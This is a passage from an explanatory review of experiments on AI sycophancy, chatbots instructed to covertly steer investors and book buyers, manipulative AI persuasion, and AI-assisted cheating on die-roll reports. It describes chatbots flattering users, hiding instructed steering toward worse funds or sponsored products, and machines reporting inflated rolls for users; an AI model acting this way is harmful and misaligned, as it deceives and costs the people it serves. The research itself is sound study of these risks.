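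The measure also leaves out any shift that both groups share. In the five financial tasks, the more sycophantic chatbot lowered choices by 0.19 SD among people who leaned up and by 0.07 SD among people who leaned down, so the gap between the groups shrank by 0.12 SD. The 0.07 SD drop could be due to chance. If a chatbot lowered everyone's choices by the same amount, for instance by making every investor more cautious, the measured effect would be zero.

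### What experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers, mainly from economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the result. About 85% correctly expected the baseline chatbot to be sycophantic. Assuming it was, 82.3% expected choices to diverge, and only 10% expected convergence as large as the experiment found. Most of those who predicted convergence thought flattery would backfire, so that more of it would bring people's choices closer together, but the experiment found the opposite. Six of the 249 correctly predicted both that the sycophantic chatbot would make choices converge and that its sycophancy would reduce that convergence.

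The survey probably encouraged researchers to predict divergence. It defined sycophancy, then asked them to predict a chatbot's effect assuming it was sycophantic. Researchers told only that people would discuss a decision with something like ChatGPT might have thought more about the information those people would get.

The 82.3% also includes people who predicted a very small divergence. Of the 249 experts, 110 also made predictions for individual tasks, which averaged a divergence of only 0.08 SD. Experts could win a $100 gift card for these task predictions, but the overall prediction behind the 82.3% was unpaid. The survey is good evidence that the result was not obvious in advance, but weaker evidence that experts firmly believed chatbots cause divergence.

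### Whether convergence is an improvement

Seven of the thirty tasks have a correct answer, such as the tax due on an income of $50,000. On these tasks, the baseline chatbot reduced the average error by 0.12 SD. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced it by 0.10 or 0.04 SD, depending on whether the calculation adjusts for differences between people and tasks. Neither reduction differs reliably from the baseline chatbot's.

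The best choice in the other 23 tasks depends at least partly on what the participant wants. In the public goods game, the participant who put in $1.61 gave up about 97 cents compared with keeping it all, and the other two players gained about 64 cents each. Whether the chatbot improved that decision depends on how much the participant cares about the others.

The counting task raises the same difficulty, since people who mind the boredom less should sign up for more jobs. A chatbot that draws everyone toward the same number shrinks the gap, whether it corrects a misjudgment about how long the work takes or talks people out of what suits them.

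For these tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann rely on how certain people felt that they had made the best choice for themselves. The baseline chatbot raised this certainty by 0.12 SD, which they interpret as a sign that participants found its advice informative. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised it by 0.19 SD while stating fewer facts. Reassurance can evidently make people feel certain without informing them, so greater certainty is poor evidence that their choices improved.

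Participants also said how confident they were that the right choice lay on a particular side of a threshold, such as above $1.50 in the dictator game. On this measure, the more sycophantic chatbot drove people apart by 0.12 SD, as they became more confident in whichever side they already leaned toward. Their choices showed no clear effect, so an experiment that recorded only choices would have missed this divergence. People who are more confident in an unchanged choice may also be harder to persuade later, but the experiment ended too soon to show this.

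### Do people want more flattery?

If users prefer sycophantic models, companies have a reason to make them. After each chat, participants chose whether a future conversation should use the same chatbot or a different one. About 65% chose the same one. Among people who had just talked to the more sycophantic chatbot, the share was 1.5 percentage points lower, which could be chance. They also rated it slightly less useful and enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points respectively on a five-point scale. Using the newer of the two underlying models raised the share choosing the same chatbot by about 5 points, so people seem to have noticed differences that mattered to them.

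These choices had tiny stakes. Each participant made about six, and the researchers carried out one choice for 1% of participants, so each choice had roughly a one-in-600 chance of deciding which chatbot appeared in one later conversation. The result doesn't suggest that people wanted the extra flattery, but the dislike it suggests is too small to put much pressure on companies.

Other research found a stronger preference for sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people discuss real conflicts in their lives and found that sycophantic AI increased their desire to keep using the model. Conlon and Schwardmann note that this study compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to be the opposite, while their own compared ordinary sycophancy with a higher level of it. People may well prefer some validation to none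 without wanting more than they already get.

Participants did not seem to seek advice on the decisions where it distorted their choices most. The baseline chatbot's effect was almost identical whether they had wanted the conversation (a convergence of 0.201 SD) or not (0.198 SD). When participants chose which tasks to discuss, they more often wanted help with complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer.

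### Flattery that people expect

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence by suggesting that people expect a chatbot to be sycophantic and correct for it. In their model, the chatbot has its own imperfect estimate of the best choice, *s*. It shifts its message by an amount β toward the user's side, so it recommends *s* + β to someone who leans up and *s* − β to someone who leans down. Users don't know β, but they expect it to be some amount *b*. They remove *b* from the message and then combine what is left with their own estimate, giving the chatbot a weight *w* and themselves 1 − *w*. If the users' own estimates are a distance *G* apart, the conversation changes the gap by

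*w* × [2(β − *b*) − *G*].

Suppose one user thinks the best gift to a stranger is $2, another thinks it is $1, and the chatbot's own estimate is $1.50. To flatter them, the chatbot shifts its recommendation 20 cents toward each user's view, so it recommends $1.70 to the first and $1.30 to the second. Both users expect this and work out that its estimate is $1.50. If they give that estimate a weight of one fifth, the first user sends 0.8 × $2 + 0.2 × $1.50 = $1.90, and the second sends 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $1.50 = $1.10. The gap between them falls from $1 to 80 cents, even though the chatbot flattered them both.

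If the chatbot flatters by 60 cents while users still expect 20, it recommends $2.10 and 90 cents. Users correct these to $1.90 and $1.10 and send $1.98 and $1.02, so the gap falls only to 96 cents. These results are close to what the experiment found, where the baseline chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap and the more sycophantic one closed very little. For choices to diverge, the chatbot would have to flatter by more than 70 cents, recommending over $2.20 to someone who had $2 in mind.

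A naive user who expects no flattery takes the message at face value. If both users are naive and the chatbot flatters by 20 cents, they send $1.94 and $1.06, a gap of 88 cents. Naive users still converge, though less than sophisticated ones, because even the slanted recommendations are closer together than the users' own first ideas. Sophisticated users are therefore not necessary to explain why a mildly sycophantic chatbot draws people together. They are necessary only for the claim that ordinary flattery does no damage on average, which rests on the assumption that users' expectations are right on average.

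Conlon and Schwardmann offer some indirect support for that assumption. People who use AI at least weekly, and so should know what to expect, converged more after talking to the baseline chatbot. But frequent users also found the chats more useful, and greater trust in the advice would produce the same pattern. Participants who named flattery when asked about the downsides of AI tools should be the ones who allow for it, but the chatbot's effect on them was not significantly different.

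The model also implies that unexpected flattery should lose its effect once people get used to it. The more sycophantic chatbot produced no convergence in participants' first five tasks and 0.07 SD in their last five, which is the right direction but could easily be chance. The baseline chatbot's effect showed no clear trend either, at 0.179 SD in the first five tasks and 0.236 in the last five. (The text of the paper gives the first of these as 1.79, but the table in its appendix shows that this is a misprint.)

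### What in the conversation changed people's minds

Most of the evidence that information drove the convergence comes from comparing conversations with one another. Choices converged more after chats in which the baseline chatbot stated more checkable facts, raised more arguments against the user's leaning or, in tasks with a correct answer, mentioned a number close to it. The share of supporting arguments predicted choices better than agreement did, and flattering language predicted them least. People seem to have responded more to which arguments they heard than to compliments.

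These comparisons are correlational, because nobody assigned the facts and arguments at random within a condition. The chatbot responds to what the user writes, so a participant determined to keep all the money may write messages that prompt supporting arguments, and would have kept the money anyway. Conlon and Schwardmann partly avoid this problem by analyzing only the chatbot's replies to the prewritten opening messages. Tasks with more slanted opening replies also showed less convergence, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

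Extra time to think is another possible cause, since people in the control condition decided immediately. Conlon and Schwardmann found that longer chats did not produce more convergence. But every chat had to last between two and a half and four minutes, so this is weak evidence about the effect of three minutes of thought compared with none. The results from the more sycophantic chatbot don't rule out thinking time either, because it might have drawn people together while the extra flattery pushed them apart. A fourth condition, in which people spent three minutes writing about the decision without an AI, would have separated the effect of thinking time from that of the AI. The improvement in accuracy does suggest that information played a role, since in the Nairobi experiment an extra minute on a problem was associated with almost no gain.

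A chat of a few minutes also leaves out much of what worries people about sycophancy. Each conversation was about a new and mostly impersonal decision, and the chatbot had only the information the participant gave it. *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, a news article from MIT's LIDS research laboratory, describes a user study of longer interactions, in which models have much more context and memory to draw on. The researchers designed it after they searched the literature and found no studies of sycophantic behavior over long-term use.

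Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues have since followed users for three weeks. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, they report that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. A user could make better tax estimates after talking to a chatbot and still come to find friends and family less satisfying to talk to.

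## AI advisers instructed to steer people's choices

A bank or a bookseller could instruct its chatbot to favor the seller over the user, and following its advice might then cost the user money. To measure that cost, researchers have to know which choice is bad for the user. Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't know this for most of the thirty decisions they studied, because the best choice depended on what the participant wanted.

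In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) removed this difficulty by having participants choose between two investment funds, one of which paid less than the other whatever the market did.

### A fund that is worse in every outcome

Each participant set up a six-period savings plan and received 100 units of experimental money, worth 25 pence, each period. They first decided how many units, from 15 to 100, to put into an index fund every period. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. Each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and otherwise fell by 10%.

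Participants only then saw the exact fees of two funds that tracked this index. Fund A took 2 units out of every contribution and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%. For almost any given contribution, one fund is better, although the fees look like a trade-off.

To see why, let *x* be the contribution per period, β the fee on each contribution and α the share that the fund takes at the end. The fund pays out

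(x − β) × (1 − α) × M

where M is the combined growth of the six contributions. M depends on the market, but both funds track the same index, so M is the same for both and can't change which one pays more. Fund A is better whenever

(x − β<sub>A</sub>)(1 − α<sub>A</sub>) > (x − β<sub>B</sub>)(1 − α<sub>B</sub>)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *x* gives

x < [β<sub>B</sub>(1 − α<sub>B</sub>) − β<sub>A</sub>(1 − α<sub>A</sub>)] / (α<sub>A</sub> − α<sub>B</sub>)

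With the fees in the experiment, the right-hand side is (6 × 0.97 − 2 × 0.91) / (0.09 − 0.03) = 4 / 0.06, or about 66.7. Participants could invest only whole units, so Fund A was better for contributions of up to 66 units and Fund B for contributions of 67 or more. Before any growth, someone who contributed 50 units kept 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 in Fund A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 in Fund B. Someone who contributed 100 kept 89.18 in Fund A and 91.18 in Fund B.

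Economists say that the better fund dominates the worse one. Choosing a dominated fund is a clear sign of harm because no taste or belief can justify it, whereas a person who follows a chatbot into the riskier of two ordinary funds may simply like risk or expect a boom. According to Greubel and colleagues, US regulators use similar reasoning when they hold that a broker who recommends the costlier of two otherwise equal products is not acting in the customer's best interest.

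The loss is certain but small. M averages about 11.1, so a participant who contributed 100 units and chose the wrong fund lost about 22 units, or 5.6 pence. The average loss was largest, at about 8.6 pence, for people who contributed only 15 units, and was a fraction of a penny close to the threshold. The experiment can therefore show that advice made people worse off, but not that they would follow it if doing so lost them a lot of money.

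### Steering toward the better and the worse fund

Greubel and colleagues recruited 4,198 people online in April and May 2026. Their final sample includes 3,700 of them, and 2,300 of these acted as investors. Everyone received £2.50 for taking part, and total earnings averaged £4.46. The investors fell into five groups:

- 300 chose a fund without advice.
- 600 first talked to a chatbot presented simply as an AI adviser.
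- 600 talked to the same chatbot, presented as their bank's. Another 600 participants represented the bank. They made no decisions, but earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund that the chatbot promoted.
- 600 talked to another participant in the role of financial adviser, who earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose a particular fund.
- 200 talked to a participant who reported working as a financial adviser, on the same terms.

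A random draw decided which fund each adviser promoted. The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, was instructed to steer undecided investors subtly toward the assigned fund and never to admit doing so. Its instructions included the investor's contribution and both sets of fees, but no arguments. When Greubel and colleagues asked the model neutrally for the better fund, it answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 test cases, so its bad advice did not come from an inability to do the arithmetic.

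Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the same share for investors with each kind of adviser.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

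Greubel and colleagues randomized which fund an adviser promoted, but not which group an investor joined. They ran the groups on different days, and the groups differed in makeup. For example, 38% of the investors without advice came from Africa, compared with 16% of those with a lay adviser. Adjusting for such differences changes the two main estimates only slightly, to 21.6 and 30.2 points. The difference between the two columns of the table, which is 52.8 points for the neutral chatbot, does not depend on this adjustment.

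The 63.7% figure also overstates how capable the unadvised investors were. Among those whose contribution made Fund B the better choice, 87.7% chose correctly, but only 28.1% did among those who should have chosen Fund A. Most people in both groups chose Fund B, probably because they looked for the lower percentage fee. The chatbot counteracted this habit in both groups, raising correct choices from 28.1% to 74.4% among those who should have chosen Fund A and lowering them from 87.7% to 48.4% among those who should have chosen Fund B. Greubel and colleagues take the drop as a sign that even investors who make sound choices are open to bad advice. But many of these investors may have chosen correctly out of habit, with no calculation of their own to weigh against the chatbot's arguments.

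Investors could barely tell that the chatbot had misled them. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot's advice at 3.75 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

Advice also moved people toward both right and wrong answers on quiz questions. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers to ten two-option questions, such as trivia and forecasts. 180 people worked alone. The others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or a human persuader, without knowing which. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question.

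People who worked alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Accuracy was 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Claude's instructions described the exchange as a role-playing game in which the partner had agreed to hear lies, so the result does not show that the model would mislead people without that framing.

In both experiments, the average over the two directions is close to the result without an adviser. It is 60.8% compared with 63.7% for the neutral chatbot and the funds, and about 69% compared with 70% for Claude and the quiz. A researcher who ignored which answer the adviser was promoting would have found almost no effect.

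### Paid human persuaders

Comparing AI with human advisers shows whether an instructed chatbot adds to the risk that consumers already face from salespeople on commission. The comparison is unfair if the human advisers have no reason to try to persuade. Greubel and colleagues gave theirs a strong incentive by paying £2.50 for a successful recommendation, roughly thirty times the most that an investor could expect to lose by following it.

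The lay advisers steered investors in both directions, but less than the bank's chatbot did. The share of correct choices was 9.9 points higher with the chatbot than with the lay advisers when both promoted the better fund, and 13.6 points lower when both promoted the worse one. The professionals came closer to matching the chatbot. Greubel and colleagues pooled the two chatbot groups for this comparison and found that the chatbots were 6.4 points more effective than the professionals at promoting the better fund, a difference that is only weakly significant. For the worse fund, the difference was 3.6 points and could easily be due to chance. The professional group had only 200 investors, too few to establish whether the chatbot steers people more effectively than professionals do.

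In the quiz, the human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the assigned answer. They raised accuracy by 7.8 points when arguing for the right answer and lowered it by the same amount when arguing for the wrong one. Claude raised it by 12.2 points and lowered it by 15.1. In a follow-up, bad advice from another model, DeepSeek v3, lowered accuracy by 17.5 points.

These human persuaders were ordinary participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a tougher comparison, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world championship debaters. They chose their issues, did research in advance, practiced for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000, but the AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. The bonuses gave the experts a reason to try hard, but they did not put money at stake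 for the people being persuaded.

The same experiments offer the best evidence of why AI does better. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. This suggests that much of the AI's advantage comes from supplying more information faster than a person can type. The quiz fits this explanation, since Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. But Liu and colleagues found that Claude's success was more closely linked to words of complete certainty, such as "completely" or "totally", than to the number of words. That link is only a correlation, whereas the other experiments directly restricted the AI's speed and message length.

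Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, and it gave the chatbot an average of 6.2 out of 9 and the human advisers 4.7. Controlling for this score reduced the difference in their success from 12.2 points to 2.2. But the rater was the same model as the chatbot, so it may favor its own style, although a model from another company gave similar results. The score also does not identify what made the advice convincing.

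Claude's advantage over human persuaders in the quiz shrank with repetition. At first, people chose the answer it argued for about 13 percentage points more often, but the gap narrowed by about one point per question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. People who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less often afterward, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Some of this drop may be because people who know more see through more bad advice. But Liu and colleagues found no such drop with human persuaders, so people may have been learning to distrust Claude in particular. The investors in the fund experiment made only one choice, so they had no chance to learn.

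### Disclosed interests and "Sponsored" labels

Telling investors about the bank's interest, which should help them discount its chatbot's advice, did not clearly protect them. Those who knew that the bank would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose followed the chatbot about as often as those who knew of no such interest. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of the informed investors chose correctly, compared with 34.4% for the neutral chatbot. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about 7 points worse to 9 points better, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

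The disclosure was also vague, because investors knew the advice might be slanted but not which fund would earn the bonus. Unlike a user who expects flattery, they did not know in which direction to correct the advice.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a disclosure that revealed which way the AI was steering people. They asked 2,012 US readers of e-books to choose one book, which they expected to receive after the study, from a catalog of 5,495. A computer randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Five leading AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, took turns as the chatbot, and their results did not differ significantly.

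Participants also said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average score.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
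| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Most of the effect came from the instruction to promote, since a chatbot that only displayed the sponsored books first did little better than chance. The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Here too, a moderate benefit is possible, since a simple 95% interval reaches about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues also collected the data with labels about two weeks after the data without them, so people were not randomly assigned to these two conditions.

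The transcripts suggest that labeling a sponsored book as an advertisement may have so little effect because the label doesn't show that the chatbot has talked down the other four. The models rarely made demonstrably false claims about the sponsored books. More often they undersold the others by adding caveats or describing them in a few flat words. Both practices predicted successful steering better than praise for the sponsored books did, though this is again a correlation.

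Participants may also have noticed the labels but not cared. The computer chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest, and participants with no strong preference had little reason to avoid them. In the fund experiment, by contrast, taking the chatbot's advice to choose the worse fund always cost something.

Telling the models to hide their intent roughly halved the detection score, but it also reduced sponsored choices by about a third. Even so, the models sold sponsored books to twice as many people as expected by chance.

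### Slanted conversation against slanted reading

In the largest of these studies, every group chose with slanted information. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with a total of 10,101 participants, one experiment for each combination of three topics and three countries. The 3,603 policy participants considered whether to support a proposal, such as a reform of farm subsidies in India. The 3,309 finance participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one. The 3,189 health participants compared two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

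Participants first marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100. A third then turned over cards with arguments that favored one side. The others discussed the topic for at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to favor one side. One version of the instructions also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The other gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive the participant or make things up.

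Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if a person who began on the opposite side crossed the midpoint. They counted it as strengthened if a person who began neutral or on the promoted side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, such as from 60 to 80. Participants could then sign a petition or agree to see an adviser, neither of which involved money. They could also commit part of a bonus of a few dollars by donating to a campaign group, investing in their chosen mix of funds or ordering a trial of their supplement. Participants believed these stakes were real, but the researchers did not carry them out.

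The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome after a conversation with the odds after reading the cards. A ratio of 1 means the conversation worked no better than the cards. In finance, 153 card readers flipped and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. Among people who talked to the model with manipulative instructions, 327 flipped and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. Dividing the second odds by the first, before rounding, gives an odds ratio of 3.44.

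| Outcome | Model's instructions | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Manipulate | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| | Goal only | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Belief flipped | Manipulate | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| | Goal only | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Commitment without money | Manipulate | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Goal only | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | Manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
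| | Goal only | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

An asterisk marks a ratio whose 95% interval excludes 1. Telling the model to manipulate people made no clear difference to their commitments, though it helped change some beliefs in finance and health. The effects also varied between countries, particularly between India and the other two.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. But the model with manipulative instructions strengthened the beliefs of 49% of eligible people in finance, 56% in policy and 59% in health, which is the reverse order. The ratio of model to cards is high in finance because the cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs there, compared with 47% in policy and 58% in health. Finance does come first for flipped beliefs, at 65%, so the weak cards don't fully explain the ranking.

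A conversation may have had an effect even if its ratio is below 1. In health, the model given only a goal strengthened 50% of beliefs, and the cards strengthened 58%. Both may have persuaded many people, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards, which were made to look like reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing.

In the fund experiment, the size of the effect depended on the comparison. When the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund, it lowered correct choices by 28.5 points compared with no advice, but by only 13.6 points compared with a lay adviser who promoted the same fund. The larger number applies to customers who would otherwise have chosen alone, and the smaller one to a bank that replaces its salespeople with a chatbot. The comparison with cards is of the second kind, since it measures the effect of replacing a biased leaflet with a biased conversation.

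### Whether the steering cost people anything

A shift toward the promoted option shows that the adviser influenced people's choices. To show that this influence also left them worse off, an experiment needs options that rank the same for every participant and a comparison group that chose without the adviser. The fund experiment and the quiz have both. In the quiz, participants were paid for accuracy, and their accuracy fell by 15.1 points when Claude argued for the wrong answers.

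The money commitments in the DeepMind study are harder to interpret. A donation costs the donor money, but whether it leaves them worse off depends on how much they care about the cause. Whether choosing one supplement over the other leaves someone worse off also depends on the person, since neither was better for everyone.

In finance, staking money on the choice may even have been a good idea. Participants in the US and the UK could keep an extra dollar or pound, or stake it on the mix of funds they had chosen. The stake would double if the mix grew by more than 5%, halve if it fell by more than 5%, and otherwise stay the same. In the descriptions participants saw, the stable fund might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, so people who had put everything into it could double their stake without risking any of it. The risky fund might gain or lose 25%, so if good and bad years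 were equally likely, a staked dollar would be worth $1.25 on average. The model with manipulative instructions raised the share of people who staked some of the money from 52% to 62%. This is evidence of influence, but most participants had good reason to stake the money, given the terms they saw.

To test whether the steering had left participants worse off, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 in place of the book they had chosen. If the chatbot had talked people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the five conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created genuine conviction.

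The test is too coarse to support much confidence in that conclusion. It detects a loss only if steering lowers the book's value to the reader from above $1 to below $1. It would miss the loss to someone steered from a book worth $5 to them to one worth $2, who would keep the book either way, or from one worth 80 cents to one worth 20 cents, who would take the dollar either way. About two thirds of participants took the dollar, so most placed little value on the book, whichever one it was. Participants also chose between the book and the dollar while still under the influence of the sales talk.

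After learning which books were sponsored, participants could choose again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups where the chatbot had promoted sponsored books, and by 1.2 points in the search group. About 35% had first kept the book, so a 5-point drop means roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. Some may have realized they did not want the book, while others may have resented the manipulation and rejected a book they would have enjoyed.

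In a finer test, participants would name the smallest sum they would accept in place of each of several books before the chatbot recommends one, under a payment rule that rewards honest answers. The researcher could then compare the value they gave the book they chose with the highest value they gave a book they passed over. The same approach would help with financial advice, where few harmful recommendations involve a dominated fund. A chatbot that steers a cautious saver into a risky but legitimate investment may do far more harm than the loss of the nine pence at stake in the fund experiment, and researchers could detect that harm only by measuring the saver's own preferences.

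## Cheating and trading through AI

People also let AI act for them, for example by filling in a form or bargaining over a price. Surveys are a poor way to study the results, because users may not admit that they wanted the AI to cheat and may not know that a better AI would have gotten them a better price. Researchers have used real payments to avoid both problems.

### A die roll that nobody else sees

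*Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) introduced what has become a standard test of honesty. Students in Zurich rolled a die in private and reported the result, so none of them risked being caught in a lie. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs, worth about 80 cents each, and a 6 earned nothing. If everyone was honest, each number would be reported about equally often. The table compares that even split with the reports of 389 first-time participants.

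| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Actual reports | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

People who claim nothing are presumably telling the truth, since few would lie to earn less. A 6 paid nothing, and an honest person rolls one a sixth of the time. Since 6.4% of people claimed nothing, at most 6 × 6.4%, or about 39%, would have been honest whatever they rolled.

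A similar calculation gives an upper limit on the share *L* who would claim 5 francs whatever they rolled. If everyone else claims 5 francs only after rolling a 5, then *L* + (1 − *L*)/6 = 0.35, so *L* is 22%. The true share is probably lower, because some of the others may have rolled a 4 and claimed 5. Many liars also stopped short of the maximum, since 27% of students claimed 4 francs, perhaps to look or feel honest.

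When 34 other students could choose their payment without rolling a die, 29 took all 5 francs, so modesty explains little of this restraint.

The method needs large groups. In one set of sessions, two of 79 students claimed nothing at the normal stakes, compared with nine of 80 when the stakes were three times as high. Multiplying these shares by six would put the honest share at no more than 15% in the first group and 68% in the second, but only seven people account for that gap. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi could not distinguish the difference between the two groups' reports from chance variation.

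*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 papers that used private die rolls or coin flips, with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people took only about 23% of what they could have gained by lying, and this share did not change as the possible gain rose from a few cents to $50. Within that range, experiments with small payments seem to measure this kind of dishonesty about as well as those with larger ones.

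### Advice to cheat

AI can encourage people to lie. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the result for 50 pence per point, with one in ten participants actually paid. Most participants first read a short text urging them to be honest or to claim more than they rolled. Other participants wrote some of these texts, and GPT-J, a small language model trained on those participants' texts, wrote others.

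Honest reports would average 3.5. The average was 3.99 without advice and 4.60 after AI-written advice to cheat. Leib and colleagues describe this as a 15% increase, but they calculate it from the full averages, which include the 3.5 points that honest people would report. The excess over 3.5 rose from 0.49 to 1.10, or from about 20% to 44% of the maximum, so the advice more than doubled the amount of cheating.

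Human-written advice to cheat had almost the same effect, with an average report of 4.59. Participants could not tell which texts came from the AI, and those who knew that an AI had written their advice cheated just as much.

Advice to be honest had no clear effect on cheating. Reports averaged 4.01 after the AI-written version, but the 95% interval includes a reduction of 0.28 points, which would have removed more than half of the cheating.

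In *Replication Report*, Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025) reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the main results. They recruited no new participants, so their work cannot show whether a current chatbot would have the same effect.

A later paper, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), did use a current chatbot, but for a different moral choice. Participants talked to ChatGPT-5.5, to another person or to nobody, then decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. This doesn't conflict with the cheating result, because all the advice to cheat pushed people in one direction, whereas a conversation about a donation may raise some gifts and lower others. The control group stated no initial preference, so comparing the groups cannot show whether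 people with opposite leanings converged.

### Letting a machine tell the lie

In these experiments, participants still had to enter the false number themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, let participants have a machine do the reporting. Participants all saw the same ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls were worth 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if reported as all sixes, so cheating could earn a participant at most 25 cents extra.

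Unlike in Zurich, the rolls appeared on a computer screen, so the researchers could see exactly who had cheated. People tend to be more honest in this version of the task, which probably helps explain why 95% of those who reported their own rolls told the truth. Other participants had to let a simple program report for them, and they instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Fully honest |
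|---|---|---|
| Participant | Entered each roll | About 95% |
| Machine following rules | Chose what it should report for each number | About 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Picked an honest, a partly inflated or an all-sixes set of reports | About 50% |
| Machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were similar. The type of instruction did not affect how many delegated, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the instructions could be vague.

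Their explanation is that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the research, compares this to asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it.

The four honesty rates are not strictly comparable, however, because choosing at random would produce different rates. The dial had seven positions, and Köbis and colleagues counted only one as honest, so someone who set it at random would be "honest" 14% of the time, close to the 15% in the table. Someone who chose at random among the example sets would be "honest" 33% of the time.

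A follow-up suggests that random choices are not the main reason. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues gave 788 people the same kind of dial in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (2025). With the original labels, 31% chose maximum profit and 11% chose maximum accuracy. Random choices would have put about 14% at each end. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication.

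Engelmann and colleagues also tested the explanation. They let half the participants preview what the machine would report at each setting. These participants tried more settings and predicted their earnings more accurately, but they cheated just as much as the others. Relabeling the dial had a much larger effect. When its ends read "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", the share choosing full honesty rose from 11% to 30%, and the share choosing maximum cheating fell to 20%.

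People therefore don't seem to need uncertainty about what the machine will do in order to cheat, but a respectable word for cheating helps. Some may have read "maximize profit" as permission, since the researchers offered it as an option. In that case, fewer people knowingly cheated than the dial settings suggest. But even with "cheating" written on the dial, 70% chose something other than full honesty.

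### Asking in words, and who complies

Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions, as most people do with a chatbot, instead of setting a dial. Each participant wrote instructions for both a chatbot and a human agent, who would report die rolls for them. One participant, quoted by Scientific American, told the AI to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

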